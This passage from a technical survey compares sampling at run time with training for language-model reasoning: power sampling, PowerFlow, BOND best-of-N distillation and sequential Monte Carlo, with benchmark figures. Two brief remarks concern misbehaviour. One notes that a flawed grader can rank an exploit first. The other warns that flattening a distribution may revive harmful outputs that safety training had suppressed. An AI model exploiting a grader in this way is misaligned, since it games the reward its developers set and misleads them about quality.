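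The rejection loop also needs a limit on the number of attempts. If a prompt has no acceptable answer, or the model almost never produces one, the loop could run indefinitely. A deployed system needs a fallback for when it reaches the limit, such as a fixed refusal, and for some prompts that fallback may be its usual output.

### Sampling from a power distribution

Power distributions allow a closer comparison because researchers have both sampled from them at run time and trained models to match them. With an exponent of 4, a text twice as likely as another under the base model becomes 16 times as likely.

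This target does not depend on a reward, so it can help only where more likely answers tend to be right. In the four-answer example, it raises the probability of A, a wrong answer, from 50% to 88%.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, approximate the distribution with a Markov chain, a series of random changes to a text:

1. Extend the text by 192 tokens, using the base model at a temperature of 0.25.
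2. Choose a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything after it.
3. Keep the new version y′ with probability min(1, π₀(y′)⁴·q(y | y′)/(π₀(y)⁴·q(y′ | y))), where q gives the probability of proposing one version from the other. Otherwise, keep the old version y.
4. After ten attempted rewrites, move on to the next block.

The partition function cancels from the ratio, so nobody has to compute it. In the four-answer example, if the base model proposed whole answers, the chain would accept a move from A to B with probability (0.3/0.5)³ = 0.216 and always accept a move from B to A. Over a long run, these probabilities give A and B the right relative frequencies.

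Karan and Du estimate that an answer of average length, 679 tokens, requires generating 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Their formula is an approximation for long texts, and adding up the four blocks separately gives about 14 times as many. By the same formula, the multiple grows with length and would reach about 100 for a chain of thought of 8,000 tokens if the block size stayed the same.

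Power sampling raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% for the same model trained with GRPO. Lowering the temperature alone gave 69.0%, so most of the improvement didn't require the Markov chain. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, power sampling scored 57.3% and GRPO 53.7%. The largest lead over GRPO, 59.8 points on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, is a poor measure of power sampling because GRPO had reduced that model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

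Power sampling also kept more coverage than GRPO. With several attempts per problem, it solved more MATH500 problems than GRPO, and with many attempts it did as well as the base model. The developer can also choose how much compute to use on each question. Two attempted rewrites per block gave accuracy within 3 to 4 points of that with ten.

### Training toward a power distribution

*PowerFlow* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model toward a power distribution with trajectory balance. The main difficulty was that the power distribution strongly favors short texts. If a typical token has a log-probability of −0.5, another 100 tokens lower a text's log-probability by 50 nats under the base model and by 200 nats with an exponent of 4. Training directly toward this distribution, whether with trajectory balance or with KL-penalized reinforcement learning, quickly shortened the answers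 until they were useless. Using the average log-probability per token as the score worked better at first, but the model then learned to write repetitive text.

PowerFlow divides the whole log-ratio between policy and target by the answer's length and estimates a normalizing constant per token. Apart from a formatting penalty, a policy with zero loss would satisfy

π_θ(y) = π₀(y)⁴·exp(−λ·|y|)

where |y| is the number of tokens and λ is the logarithm of the constant. In the example above, λ = −1.5 adds 1.5 nats per token and exactly offsets the additional penalty on a typical token. Answers of equal length keep the relative probabilities that the power distribution gives them.

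Chen and colleagues prove that, among all distributions with the same average length, this correction gives the one closest to the power target. This is the second section's result for fixed averages, with length as the feature. But nobody chooses the average length here. It depends on λ, which is set to make the probabilities sum to 1, so the proof doesn't show that the length is right. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the correction changed the order of about 9% of answer pairs relative to the uncorrected power distribution.

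The formatting penalty effectively filters out answers that aren't in the required box, even though it is only −0.5 per token before multiplication by 4. In the zero-loss distribution, it divides the probability of a 600-token unboxed answer by e¹²⁰⁰.

Here are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent:

| Method | MATH500 | Olympiad | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
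| Base model | 46.7 | 22.3 | 12.3 | 4.2 | 34.5 | 29.7 | 25.0 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 34.0 | 23.1 | 7.7 | 47.7 | 34.1 | 35.9 |
| Power sampling | 72.2 | 39.5 | 23.3 | 10.0 | 57.5 | 36.3 | 39.8 |
| PowerFlow | 78.1 | 40.1 | 20.0 | 14.4 | 63.4 | 37.0 | 42.2 |
| GRPO | 78.4 | 42.5 | 22.7 | 12.9 | 63.4 | 34.4 | 42.4 |

PowerFlow beats power sampling by 2.4 points on average and generates each answer only once. It almost matches GRPO even though its training uses no correct answers.

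PowerFlow's lead over power sampling on the larger model doesn't show that training approximates the power distribution better than sampling does, because formatting could account for the whole lead. Only PowerFlow learned to put its answers in a box, which helps an automatic grader find them. On the 1.5-billion-parameter version of the model, training with the formatting penalty and an exponent of 1 raised the average from 20.9% to 29.9%, and full PowerFlow reached 34.3%, so formatting could account for two-thirds of PowerFlow's gain there.

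PowerFlow's steps take about 10% longer than GRPO's (109.7 seconds compared with 100.1 on eight H100 processors). At the same learning rate, PowerFlow needs about twice as many steps, but tripling the rate removes most of that difference. One pass through its 18,000 training questions, with 16 answers to each, generates 288,000 answers. Karan and Du estimate that sampling at run time generates 7.84 extra answers' worth of tokens per question. At that rate, it would take about 37,000 questions for the extra tokens to match those generated in one pass of training, not counting the compute for gradients.

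Chen and colleagues also used an exponent of 0.5, which makes unlikely texts more common, on models that had been fine-tuned to follow instructions. The models' stories, poems and jokes became more varied, and a judging model rated them better. Chen and colleagues warn that flattening the distribution this way could bring back harmful outputs that safety training had made rare.

### When a better sample gives a worse answer

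Getting closer to the power distribution helps only if that distribution is a good target. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied Karan and Du's method to Qwen3-4B-Base on competition problems. On AIME 2025, power sampling scored 13.75%, compared with 9.58% for ordinary sampling and 13.33% for greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. On 90 problems from the three previous years, power sampling scored 10.00%, no better than ordinary sampling and below greedy decoding's 11.11%.

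Across these problems, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Language models often give repeated text a high probability because it is easy to predict, and raising that probability to the fourth power favors it further. A longer Markov chain could therefore reduce accuracy even as it gets closer to the target distribution.

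Karan and Du's chain may stop well short of its target, judging by the length of its answers. They averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for the base model. Training directly toward the same kind of distribution made Chen and colleagues' models write extremely short answers. If the exact distribution does favor very short texts, ten local rewrites per block are probably too few to find them, and the sampler may work partly because it misses them.

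### Distilling best-of-N selection

Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward. With a yes/no verifier, it fails only when all N answers fail, which has probability (1 − Z)^N. For graded rewards without ties, the probability of returning y is

F(y)^N − G(y)^N

where F(y) is the probability that a random answer is no better than y, and G(y) is the probability that it is strictly worse. Suppose a grader ranks the four answers from A, the worst, to D, the best:

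| Answer | Base model | Best of 4 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.96 |

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to reproduce the best-of-N distribution in a single draw. When individual texts are all unlikely, the target is very nearly π₀(y)·F(y)^(N−1), renormalized. This is a reward-tilted distribution with reward log F(y) and β = 1/(N − 1). The target depends only on how the answers rank, so doubling every reward leaves it unchanged. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes the method harder to exploit, but if a flawed grader ranks an exploit first, the target will still favor it.

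BOND minimizes a weighted sum of forward and reverse KL, known as the Jeffreys divergence. The forward term fine-tunes the policy on the best of N sampled answers, and the reverse term scores the policy's own answers by their estimated rank among base-model answers. In a summarization test with N = 8, weighting the two terms equally reduced both divergences and produced answers that ranked about as high as those from reverse KL alone. Answers from forward KL alone ranked lower.

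Training with a large N takes a lot of compute, so the practical version repeatedly distills the best of two. The best of two samples from a best-of-two distribution is equivalent to the best of four from the original, and six rounds are equivalent to the best of 64. Instead of running separate rounds, the program compares the policy with a slowly moving average of its earlier versions. For each prompt, it needs only one answer from the policy and two from this average. The policy's answer gets a reward of −log 16 if it is worse than both of the others, and 0 otherwise. An answer of median quality is worse than both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −log 2, which equals log F(y), as intended.

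With batches of 128 prompts, each training step generates 384 answers. Best-of-16 selection draws 15 extra answers for each one it selects, so one training step requires as much generation as the extra draws for about 26 selected answers.

On Gemma 7B, BOND achieved a higher reward at a given divergence from the starting model than REINFORCE with any of four KL penalties. Google also used BOND for the Gemma 1.1 models. The Gemma experiments compare BOND only with another training method, so they don't measure how much quality distillation loses relative to best-of-N selection.

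Repeated distillation also changes the target each round. N effectively grows and the policy approaches the single highest-ranked answer, as the last column of the table shows, so somebody has to decide when to stop. Sessa and colleagues mention that Amini, Vieira and Cotterell proposed the same best-of-N target in 2024 but trained with reverse KL alone.

### Trained policies inside run-time samplers

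Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) generates many texts in parallel. After each token or block, it estimates how promising each partial text is, copies the best ones and drops others. A perfect estimate would equal the factor ψ from the first section, the probability that the base model completes the text acceptably.

Suppose we sample 1,000 partial answers from the base model in the four-answer example. After one token, 650 begin with the A/C token and 350 with the B/D token. ψ is 0.23 for the first group and 1 for the second, so the weighted counts are 150 and 350. Resampling in these proportions gives the target proportions of 30% and 70%.

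*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) explains that, in practice, developers have to learn approximate estimates. SMC can therefore require training too, and a break-even calculation has to include it.

For power distributions, *Power-SMC* (2026) reports accuracy comparable to the Markov chain's at 7 to 40 times the speed. Power-SMC can generate its texts together in one batch, whereas the chain must finish each rewrite before starting the next, so the speedup may come more from reduced waiting than from less total computation. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) also proposes an approximation meant to need less computation, which works by correcting low-temperature sampling. The amount of computation is a serious obstacle to the original Markov chain method, and *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) likewise found that it needs considerably more at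 run time than the alternatives.

*Power-SMC* also compares its sampler with models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning. The sampler kept solving more problems with more attempts, while the fine-tuned models stopped improving. But those models were trained on a reward, not on the power distribution, so the difference could come from the target as much as from the choice between training and sampling.

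*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) offers a way to make such comparisons fairer. Its method learns the estimates for partial texts and uses SMC to measure a model's KL divergence from the target in both directions. Together, the two values would distinguish outputs the model misses from those it produces too often, which accuracy alone can't do.

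SMC can also use a trained policy to propose the next tokens, if it corrects for the difference between the policy's probabilities and the target's. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) combines training and SMC in this way for diffusion models and points out that any fine-tuned model can supply the proposals. SMC needs fewer texts with a good policy, but a narrow policy can make it less efficient than using the base model for proposals.

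One could test this combination directly by using PowerFlow's trained model to propose rewrites in Karan and Du's Markov chain, with PowerFlow's length-corrected distribution as the target for both the model and the chain. If a few accepted rewrites improved the answers, the trained model's remaining error in matching the target would be reducing accuracy. If the rewrites brought the samples closer to the target without making more of them correct, it would be better to use further computation to choose a different target.
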